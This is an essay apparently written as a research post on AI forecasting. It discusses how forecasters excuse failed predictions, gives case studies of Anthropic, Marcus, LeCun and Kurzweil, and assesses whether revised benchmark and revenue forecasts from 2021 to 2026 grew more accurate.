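**The test was unfair.** Forecasters can argue this when, for example, the conditions for their forecast didn't hold. A long government pause would excuse the AI Futures Project if the Automated Coder (AC) arrived late, because the group said in advance that its forecasts assume full-speed progress, and outsiders could see whether a pause had happened. The defence fails if nobody can tell whether the condition held. For instance, no outcome can count against the claim that AGI would have arrived if companies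 had really tried.

**There was an outside shock.** If a war cuts off the supply of advanced chips, a forecaster may need to change her probabilities even if her account of how AI improves still holds. If she gave AC a 90% chance by 2030 without any conditions, she should already have allowed for wars in that number.

**It almost happened.** Some experts predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian. They later pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Near misses can be real evidence. For example, an AI score of 84% hardly refutes a forecast of 85%. But Collins observes that almost none of Tetlock's experts applied the same excuse to rivals whose predictions had failed. A forecaster who wants credit for near misses should also count the times her correct forecasts nearly failed.

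Some forecasters say that only the timing was off. A forecaster who gave a milestone an 18% chance of arriving in 2027 has nothing to explain if it doesn't. If she gave it a 90% chance, she was probably wrong about the speed of progress, though she may still be right about where AI is heading. She should then give a new date and say what would make her abandon the claim altogether, because "not yet" on its own is compatible with any evidence.

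Some forecasters say that nobody can predict these things. That may be true, but then their original forecasts should have been vague too. According to Collins, experts who began the study thinking they were good forecasters sounded by the end as if they doubted that forecasting was worthwhile at all.

**It was the right mistake to make.** Suppose that failing to prepare for dangerous AI would do twenty times as much harm as preparing needlessly. Preparation is then worthwhile if the chance of dangerous AI is above about 5%. This is a good reason to act on a 10% forecast, but not to say 50% when one believes 10%. Tetlock tried adjusting his scores to give credit for errors on the safe side, and the hedgehogs still scored worse than the foxes.

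**It was bad luck.** Forecasts made with 90% confidence should fail one time in ten, so a single failure proves little. This defence is weaker when failures accumulate. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts at 90% has only about a 1% chance of getting six or fewer right.

A forecaster's reason for not revising should be judged mainly by whether she said beforehand what would count against her forecast. A reason she finds later can still be true. For example, AI 2027's time-horizon graph did contain an error, and the scenario's authors published its score both with and without the correction, so readers could decide how much credit to give. But people who want to excuse a failed forecast can usually find a reason, so one found later needs better evidence than one stated in advance.

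### Misremembering the forecast

A forecaster may not realise she has anything to explain. Many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had. They also remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it was stronger among hedgehogs.

One possible explanation, from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, is that people absorb new information into what they already knew so quickly that they don't notice their view has changed. Someone who gave a 20% chance to an event that then happened, but remembers saying 50%, will think her Brier score was 0.25 instead of 0.64 and will see much less need to revise.

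Whole schools of thought can feel vindicated by events they failed to predict. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls how American experts misjudged the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Liberals worried that Reagan was driving it back towards Stalinism, and conservatives thought it would never change. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, yet afterwards nearly everyone felt vindicated. Conservatives, for example, decided that American pressure had forced the Soviets to transform.

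Writing forecasts down, with probabilities and reasons, is the obvious remedy for misremembering them. Even Lifland, who kept an unusually full record, had forgotten the reasons for two of his largest changes. Tetlock found that experts remembered what they had said more accurately, though not fully, when asked to consider other ways that past events could have gone.

### Anthropic and "powerful AI"

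In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By powerful AI it meant something smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone on long tasks and to run as millions of copies. In its formal submission to the US government, Anthropic said only that such AI "could" emerge by then. In the essay Anthropic cited, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

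Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in late 2025, tried to make this forecast checkable. Its phrase "we expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" might mean 25%, so he assumed about 50%. He proposed counting the forecast as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of three things: automate AI research, automate the remote scientific work of a typical company in most fields, or automate the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. His own estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 was about 6%.

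One missed date would be weak evidence against Anthropic's general view, as Greenblatt acknowledged. Suppose a reader finds two estimates of the chance that powerful AI arrives by the predicted date equally credible: Anthropic's assumed 50% and Greenblatt's 6%. Her confidence in Anthropic's view should fall from 50% to 35% if powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, and rise to 89% if it does.

Earlier predictions would help, but Greenblatt knew of few. In March 2025 Amodei had said AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Greenblatt thought the 90% prediction had failed, though he called the situation complicated. He also disliked using the share of code written by AI as a measure. AI was probably writing most of the code Anthropic's engineers committed, but staff estimated it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

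So Greenblatt worked out what should happen along the way if powerful AI was to arrive in March 2027. He took AI 2027's timetable and compressed it to about 60% of its length:

| By | What the March 2027 date would require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering |
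| February 2027 | AI fully automates AI research |

He expected a speed-up of only about 1.75 by the end of 2026. He said in advance that if the June target was met, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15%, with a median at the start of 2031. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than in the table, he would move his forecast earlier, and he thought Anthropic should probably move its forecast later.

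Something close to that in-between case seems to have happened. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, below the table's figure for June but already above Greenblatt's for December. The comparison is loose because coding is only part of a research engineer's job. Greenblatt had also extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon to about 3 hours by the end of 2026, and METR had reported one that long by early May. He has since revised his forecast towards faster progress, as he said he would.

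Anthropic's forecast could still come true. METR's November findings make an arrival in 2027 more plausible than it was when Greenblatt wrote, though "late 2026" is nearly over. If July passes without powerful AI, the company could say that it was wrong only about the timing. That might be fair, but nobody can say how much it should concede because it never gave a probability.

### Marcus and LeCun

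The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, argued in 2022 that making them bigger would eventually stop producing worthwhile gains. In *Review of past predictions*, he wrote that comments from industry insiders in late 2024 appeared to have confirmed this. Fortune's list of his articles, *Gary Marcus*, includes a February 2025 article with the words "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI" in its headline.

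Whether Marcus was right depends on what "pure" means. AI companies later got large improvements by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, as well as by adding computing power. If he meant that enlarging the older kind of training run would bring smaller and smaller gains, the later progress doesn't refute him. But anyone who took him to mean that AI progress would slow down should have revised by now, since METR's time horizons and Anthropic's internal capability index have both been rising faster than before.

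Marcus publishes predictions every year and grades them, which is more than many critics or enthusiasts do. He gave himself seven out of seven for 2024. He had predicted no massive advance, meaning either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, along with "modest" profits and "modest" corporate adoption. One critic tested the predictions by writing out the opposite of each and asking which version fitted events better. This is a good test because it shows how much each prediction ruled out.

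In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Even if every grade is fair, a high score is weak evidence of who understands AI best unless other people expected something different. Suppose Marcus was certain that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2025 and an optimist gave it a 3% chance. The year ending without AGI would favour Marcus's view over the optimist's by a factor of only 1.03.

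Marcus's prediction that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027 is a better test. In November 2026 Lifland and his colleagues gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If it doesn't, the result will favour a forecaster who was certain it wouldn't over Lifland and his colleagues by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9. If it does, Marcus will have been badly wrong. He has also bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI won't be able to do eight of ten difficult tasks, such as writing book-length works of Pulitzer quality, by the end of 2027. He thought AI could do at most four at the end of 2025.

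In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, no matter how powerful the model became. By early 2023, chatbots trained mostly on text could answer questions like this.

LeCun still thinks that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. His failed example doesn't settle that, because a chatbot can describe what happens to the object without being able to guide a robot's hand. But he chose the example to illustrate his theory, and he said "never", so he can't attribute the failure to bad luck. He should be less confident that text can't teach a model about the physical world, even if he still thinks something else is missing.

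### Must a sceptic revise when scores rise?

The hardest case is a sceptic who accepts every benchmark result but denies that benchmarks track general ability. She says rising scores are unsurprising because AI companies train their models on problems with clear right answers, and she sees no reason to change her date for AGI.

A forecaster may be right to barely revise her forecast if she expected the progress whether or not AGI was close. Suppose she gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance, and she thought a large rise in benchmark scores this year was 90% likely if AGI arrives by then and 85% likely if it doesn't. When scores rise, Bayes' rule raises her probability only from 10% to 10.5%. Under the same rule, someone who shared her other estimates but thought the rise was only 30% likely without AGI by 2035 should go from 10% to 25%.

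But the sceptic can use this defence only if she expected the scores to rise. If she predicted a plateau and decided benchmarks were meaningless when it didn't appear, she is protecting her belief. She should also allow for being wrong about benchmarks. If she gives the other person's view of them a 20% weight, her probability should rise to about 12%. That is a small revision, but such revisions would accumulate over several surprising years.

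If benchmarks such as METR's time horizons are a poor guide to the future, forecasters should be less certain in both directions, rather than simply expecting later dates. Greenblatt doubted Anthropic's forecast mainly because it required much faster progress than METR's trend. He had some sympathy for people who rejected this argument because they didn't trust the trend. They had watched AI go from nearly useless at independent software engineering to fairly good at it in about eighteen months, and thought another eighteen might be enough to automate it.

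The sceptic also needs to say whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is stable or growing. In late 2025 Greenblatt guessed that AI's time horizon on engineering tasks inside AI companies was half of METR's figure. If horizons double every four months and the ratio stays at one half, real work is four months behind the benchmark. If the ratio is one twentieth, the delay is about 17 months. But if the horizon on real work doubles only once a year, ten doublings take ten years on real work, compared with a little over three on the benchmark. A sceptic whose forecast is decades away therefore needs a reason to expect slower growth on real work, or needs to identify an ability that AI isn't acquiring at all.

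Evidence from workplaces tests forecasts about office work more directly than another test score does. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport pointed out that agents had not succeeded in other kinds of work that year as they had in coding. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Such failures were good evidence against predictions that agents would transform office work in 2025. They are weaker evidence about 2030, since agents could have been useless in 2025 and still have been improving quickly.

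OpenAI's data from its own research tasks are better evidence about the speed of improvement. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October 2026. A sceptic who says real work is what matters should give that rise some weight, although the tasks come from one AI company and OpenAI estimated the results itself. She could reasonably ask for similar figures from hospitals or law firms, on tasks chosen at random before any AI attempts them. She could also ask whether AI can learn an unfamiliar job without special training. Her position is as testable as anyone's if she says now what result would change her mind.

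### Kurzweil's 2029

Since 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and he repeated the date in a 2024 book. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. They wrote detailed rules for the test, so Kurzweil said beforehand what would count against his forecast.

Keeping the same date for a quarter of a century is still odd. Suppose that in 1999 his expected date was 2029 with a standard deviation of ten years, and that the standard deviation is now three years. By the rule that squared revisions should on average equal the fall in variance, his expected date should typically have moved by about

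$$\sqrt{10^2-3^2}\approx 9.5\text{ years}$$

If the total movement follows a bell curve, there was only about an 8% chance that his forecast would end up within a year of where it started. Perhaps the good and bad news happened to cancel out, or he was much more certain in 1999 than he had reason to be, or he has paid little attention to news since. His date could still turn out to be right, even if he refused to revise it.

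People remember Kurzweil's forecast partly because many others have moved towards it. They pay less attention to forecasters who spent decades defending a date that has already passed. A coincidence with an 8% chance of happening is unsurprising if we pick the most striking case from dozens of forecasters.

The other cases here have a similar problem because Marcus, LeCun and Amodei are famous, and Tetlock found that more prominent experts tended to be more overconfident. LeCompte adds that the media prefer decisive hedgehogs to foxes who hedge. Forecasters who changed or kept their views without saying so publicly left no quotations to collect. These cases can show what resistance to revising looks like and when it is reasonable, but not how common it is among AI forecasters. To measure that, a researcher would have to choose a group of forecasters and record their odds before events happened,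 as Tetlock did with political experts.

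## Whether revised forecasts were more accurate

We can't yet tell whether people who revised their forecast dates for AGI moved them closer to the truth. But forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenues can be checked within a year or two. Since 2021 several groups have recorded such forecasts, and some forecast again after seeing how wrong they had been. If revising works, their later errors should be smaller.

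### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. A year later, *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts for June 2022 with the results. The forecasters had expected 12.7% on MATH, and the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU they had expected 57.1%, and the best system scored 67.5%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions.

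The forecasts for the other two benchmarks were closer to the results. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than the forecasters expected, and recognition of images altered to fool the system improved somewhat more slowly.

Much of the error on MATH came from timing. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a model its developers announced on June 30, the day the forecasts came due. The previous best was about 7%, so if the announcement had come a day later, a forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecasters were still wrong to leave almost no room for a jump of that size, but inferring a bias from one benchmark on one date is risky.

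Other people did no better. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score. Minerva reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early. Lifland called his own forecast "quite poor". He blamed some of his MMLU error on Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a distribution he could enter, but thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 that the Hypermind forecasters expected a score above 50% on MATH by 2025. When his group first released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

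On July 17, 2022, Steinhardt then registered forecasts of his own for the following June, which he scored in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. According to a commenter on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, its median for MMLU was 83%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

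Hypermind's forecasters also made a second round of forecasts. Their new MATH forecast was good, with a fairly narrow range that contained the result. Their new MMLU forecast was worse than their first. In July 2022 their median for June 2023 was 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%. The forecasts stayed open for another month, but the result was again far outside the predicted range. Measured from the July median, the error was 14 points, up from about 10 in the first round.

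One participant wondered whether the Hypermind figures included forecasts that nobody had updated. If they did, some of the second error came from people who never revised their forecasts.

Steinhardt's improvement has several possible explanations. In 2021 he had only an informal opinion, whereas in 2022 he worked out a distribution and published his reasoning. People may also be more likely to volunteer a public forecast when they have good reason to trust it. Finally, he had a much better starting point in 2022, because he knew a model had just scored about 50%.

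His reasoning was fairly good, though. He found it easy to imagine a further 14-point gain on MATH from sources such as larger models and better prompting, and the actual gain was 18 points. Most of the sources he listed seem to have contributed. He forgot that larger models usually also learn from more data, and that a new record-setting model might have had less specialised mathematical training than the previous one.

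### The 2022 tournament

Minerva was released during the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated AI risk. Participants gave their initial forecasts around July 2022 and their final ones around October. The superforecasters' initial 95th percentile for the best score on MATH in 2024 was 55%. Some of them probably hadn't heard that the best score was already 50%, and some may have run out of time.

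Participants had raised their forecasts a lot by the final stage. At least one cited Steinhardt's contest and took its results as a warning "to not underestimate future progress". The revision was in the right direction, since the best score had passed the 95th percentile of their earlier forecasts by June 2023.

It was still too small. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in 2025, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

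| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. On the Olympiad, where each group gave a simple probability, the Brier scores are about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, close to the worst possible score of 1.

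The participants were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. A forecaster who had concluded from the MATH benchmark that technology moves faster than people expect would have done worse on these questions.

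The experts' advantage on AI also disappears in the full results, where the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. A revised forecast can therefore be more accurate than the original and still be no better than extending the trend.

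The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether short-run accuracy was correlated with beliefs about existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate people had been mostly worried or mostly unworried, we could have put more trust in their view of 2100. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

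Discussion didn't always help either. On a question about the computing used for AI in 2030, experts started with much higher estimates than superforecasters and lowered them after the two groups talked. The outcome isn't known, but given how fast AI companies have increased their use of computing power since 2022, the change probably made the experts' estimates less accurate.

### Forecasts for 2025

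Anyone interested in AI forecasting could have known about these misses by the end of 2024. That winter, the website AI Digest ran a survey about what would happen in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey's design, and the research organisation Epoch AI analysed the final results. The survey had 421 respondents, though not all of them answered every question.

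The last column below shows the change the median respondent predicted as a percentage of the actual change. On OSWorld, for example, the median respondent predicted a rise of 35.5 points and the actual rise was 48.1, which gives 74%.

| Measure | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result | Share of change predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
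| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |

The MATH score rose from 6.9% to 50.3%, and the 2021 forecasters had predicted only 13% of that rise. The 2025 forecasts, made after several years of surprises, were much better, but that doesn't necessarily mean the field had learned.

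But the forecasters and the questions were different. Steinhardt's forecasters were generalists who worked for prize money, while the AI Digest respondents mostly came through the website's newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They might have forecast progress on MATH well in 2021 too. Scores on most of the 2025 benchmarks also didn't jump as suddenly after the survey closed as MATH scores did with Minerva, which made the respondents' forecasts look better.

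Some of the errors in the table came from the survey's starting values. The survey gave the best Cybench score as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents predicted a rise of 27 points. If they had added that to the correct figure, they would have predicted 72% and halved their error. OSWorld scores are hard to compare over time because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3%, which would have put the respondents' share at 85%.

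The revenue error looks less extreme than 44% when growth is measured in doublings, which suits revenue because it grows by multiplication. The median respondent predicted growth by a factor of 3.4, or about 1.8 doublings, compared with 2.7 doublings based on the table. But the table's starting figure was out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, so the true growth was 2.2 doublings, and respondents predicted about four-fifths of it. With the right starting figure and the same growth rate, their forecast would have been $22 billion. That is still well below the actual $30.4 billion, even though the respondents were unusually optimistic about AI.

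By contrast, the forecasters overestimated how much public opinion would change. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.45% to 2%, but it rose to about 0.6%.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result, with a low of 70% for Cybench. This is very good calibration and a large improvement on 2021, when both language-model results fell in the far tails of the forecasts. For revenue the share was only 58%. Revenue has no maximum, so a sensible upper limit is harder to choose than for a benchmark score, which can't pass 100%.

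The survey also included questions about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise to medium, a 65% chance of the same for autonomy, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise to high. Epoch AI counted all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The third result is debatable, because OpenAI had replaced its rating system during the year, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved. Without it, the average improves to 0.14, a fairly good score. Three questions are too few to show much, especially when the result depends on how one of them is graded.

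As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy didn't show whose long-term view was right. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030, the median date, did slightly better than the rest, by a margin that could easily be chance. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observed that respondents were about right on benchmarks, and that a naive reading would therefore put human-level AI on track for 2030. But someone can predict benchmark scores perfectly and still think they are of little use in predicting when AI will be able to do most jobs.

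### Before and after o3

About three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. Respondents who answered afterwards generally gave higher forecasts. This makes the survey a rough experiment on whether surprising news improves forecasts.

Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high after it. The error therefore shrank by about two-thirds. These figures are probably percentage points, because o3's score of 24% was already above the earlier median. If so, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 11% before the announcement and about 51% after it.

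The nearly perfect forecast of 40% combined two inaccurate ones. The early group predicted only about a quarter of the rise from 2%. The later group started from o3's reported score of 24% and predicted a further rise of about 27 points, but the final result was only 17 points higher. Part of that overshoot came from a difference in measurement. OpenAI reported the 24% itself, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, which usually give lower scores and gave o3 about 19%.

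Epoch AI's analyst later thought he had made the same mistake by updating too much on o3. In May 2025 he had expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. A jump of 22 points in a few weeks shows that the score is higher than anyone thought, but not that it will keep rising as fast.

The leaderboard also suggests that the later respondents benefited from answering later. Kokotajlo, who answered before the o3 announcement, came 41st of 413 overall and 8th of the 138 people who answered before it. So 33 of the 275 later respondents (12%) beat him, compared with 7 of the 138 early ones (5%). Nobody assigned people to answer early or late, so the later group may have been better forecasters to begin with, but the simplest explanation is that they knew more.

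### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Cotra came third in the same survey. She had registered her forecasts on December 13, 2024, about a week before o3 was announced, and reviewed them a year later on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 had greatly raised the top score. Her revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was far too low. She noted that this was the opposite of the conventional wisdom, which is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

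If she had adjusted for her errors, she would have lowered her benchmark forecasts for 2026 and raised her forecast of revenue growth. The medians she published in January for the end of 2026 show neither change very clearly.

For Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, she predicted 169. The index stood at 154 and was growing by 15.5 points a year, so her prediction was within a point of the existing trend. For METR's 50% time horizon, she predicted 24 hours. The longest at the time was Claude Opus 4.5's, at 4 hours 49 minutes. She thought the trend since 2019 implied a bit less than 20 hours, but she predicted more because growth might have sped up recently.

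For revenue, she predicted a median of $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, matching her best guess for growth in 2025. But $110 billion is 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from, and fivefold growth would have been about $150 billion. Her forecast for 2025 had also been 3.6 times the survey's starting figure, so her new median implied the same growth as before, even though she had written about underestimating revenue growth. She may have made an arithmetic error, or she may have expected growth to slow and described it loosely.

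In early March, about seven weeks after making her time-horizon forecast, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that it already seemed much too conservative. She was working at METR by then. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally because its confidence interval was wide. But the test suite had 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

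The January error doesn't seem to have come from her becoming too cautious after a year of benchmark forecasts that were too high. Her index forecast followed the trend, and her horizon forecast was slightly above it.

A change in the trend is a better explanation. Her forecast of 24 hours implied a doubling about every 5.6 months. If she had used the recent doubling time of about four months, she would have got 46 hours, above even her 80th percentile of 40. *Q1 2026 timelines update* later explained that models released in early 2026 continued a faster trend that had begun in 2024. METR's new version of its measurements, released about two weeks after her forecast, made that trend look faster still. In January she gave some weight to the possibility that the trend might have sped up. With hindsight she should have given it more, but the evidence was less clear then.

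The March revision was very large, and we can break it into parts. Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February, with about ten and a half months left in the year:

| Assumption | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| January median | 24 hours |
| New starting point, old doubling time of 5.6 months | 44 hours |
| New starting point, doubling time of 4 months | 74 hours |
| New starting point, doubling time of 3.4 months | 100 hours |

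Learning the latest score would have moved her forecast almost halfway to its new value, in proportional terms, even if she hadn't changed her mind about the speed of progress. The rest of the revision requires faster growth than the recent four-month pace, which she had other reasons to expect. AI agents had managed some precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take people weeks or months. She also thought that long tasks often break down into shorter ones. Agents that can reliably do two weeks' work might therefore manage a year's work by dividing it up, and their measured horizon could then rise sharply.

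January's forecast of 24 hours will almost certainly turn out too low, but it will be hard to establish whether 100 hours was the right correction. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks, and its new evaluations use a different mix, so the revised forecast's error may never be known precisely.

Her January post also predicted whether AI would manage ten specific tasks by the end of the year. She gave about an 80% chance to five of them, such as organising a child's birthday party, and about a 20% chance to the five harder ones, such as organising a wedding. In August she scored these predictions early in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models.

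AI had clearly completed two of the easier tasks. It had beaten a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would, and it had solved the hardest problem in that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably made a passable visual novel. Of the harder tasks, she thought AI had done one "in spirit", by proving new mathematical results good enough for a top journal, but several people doubted that it could write the paper unaided. It was unclear whether AI could do the birthday party task, and the wedding task was still a long way off.

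Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but a simple count of the milestones reached doesn't confirm this. Her probabilities implied that AI would reach five by the end of December. If these were spread evenly over the year, it should have reached about three by mid-August, and it had reached between two and four, depending on how generously one marks. Her estimate is a judgement that also takes into account progress in mathematics, which far exceeded her expectations.

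She chose not to raise her probabilities of extreme outcomes automatically in response. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Being wrong about them was therefore weaker evidence about the full automation of AI research, to which she had given a 10% chance for 2026. After January, other forecasters told her that this seemed a bit high. In March she decided that 10% was about right after all, although the same news had led her to more than quadruple her horizon forecast.

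### A panel's short-term forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys many of the same people about once a month, so it should be a good place to check whether forecasters learn. Its forecasts of two benchmarks in the winter and spring of 2025–26 were too low, or seem likely to be.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard competitive programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than forecast.

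One reader thought the institute was making too much of this. The hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant solving five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems, so by that count GPT-5.2 added only two. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time by luck, and the chance is higher for the best of many such models. The forecast was probably too low, but a score on 15 problems is a poor measure of how far off it was.

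The second was METR's 80% time horizon, which the median expert expected to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. It rose from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20 to 3.1 hours on May 8, so more than four-fifths of the predicted rise happened in under three weeks.

The forecast is odd even without that surprise. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December implies a doubling about every seven months, which is the old long-run trend. The four-month pace would have given about 6.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the same experts expected an 8-hour horizon in 2030, whereas the seven-month pace would reach it around September 2027. Group medians needn't fit together exactly, but a gap of more than two years suggests that many experts expected a sharp slowdown or didn't compare their answers. The superforecasters were more consistent, with forecasts of 3.5 hours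 and 2028.

By April the panel had had several months to consider the programming result. Its members may well have raised their time-horizon forecasts because of it, and those forecasts would then have been even lower without it. We can't tell, because the two questions concern different benchmarks.

### Did learning help?

People often conflate the claims that AI forecasters underestimated progress, that they learned from the error, and that learning made them more accurate.

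Forecasters clearly underestimated language and mathematics benchmark results in 2021 and 2022, and revenue in 2025, but they did not do so consistently. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes an analysis of 64 Metaculus questions in July 2021 that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Most of the errors on the 2025 benchmarks were small, with some forecasts too high and others too low. Adding ten points to every benchmark forecast that year would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for FrontierMath and SWE-bench.

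Steinhardt, Cotra, the tournament's superforecasters and the people who answered after o3 all learned from their misses, in the sense that they forecast more progress after seeing a surprising result. Much of what they learned was how capable AI already was. It is harder to find anyone who learned how fast AI would improve from there, which forecasters need to know to avoid being surprised again.

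The evidence on whether revised forecasts were more accurate is mixed, and thinner than the evidence on the first two claims. The superforecasters' revision on MATH brought them closer to the outcome, and the news about o3 did the same for FrontierMath. But Hypermind's second MMLU forecast had a larger error than its first, and Cotra apparently didn't apply the lesson to the number in the revenue forecast. The AI 2027 gradings can't show whether revision improved accuracy, because the test changed between them.

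The longest record from a single source shows no improvement in accuracy. The State of AI Report (2026), a review of the field, ends each year with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Its authors grade these themselves and count a partial success as half. By that standard, they got 58% of their predictions from 2018 to 2021 right, and 56% of those from 2022 to 2025. Their best year was 2019 and their second worst was 2025.

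Many of their failed predictions came true after the deadline. In 2018, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, and by 2022 chips were at the centre of it. They could correct for this by allowing more time. But they choose new predictions every year and prefer unlikely ones, so their score might not rise if they improved and also became more ambitious. They also don't attach probabilities, which makes it impossible to adjust the score for the difficulty of the predictions.

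In the geopolitical tournament, people who frequently revised their forecasts were much more accurate than people who didn't, but nobody has shown the same for AI forecasters.

### The missing study

To test whether revised forecasts were more accurate, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question before and after they revise, and score both answers. The comparison is difficult because a forecast for December is easier to make in July than in January, so nearly everyone's second forecast should be better even if they have learned only the latest result.

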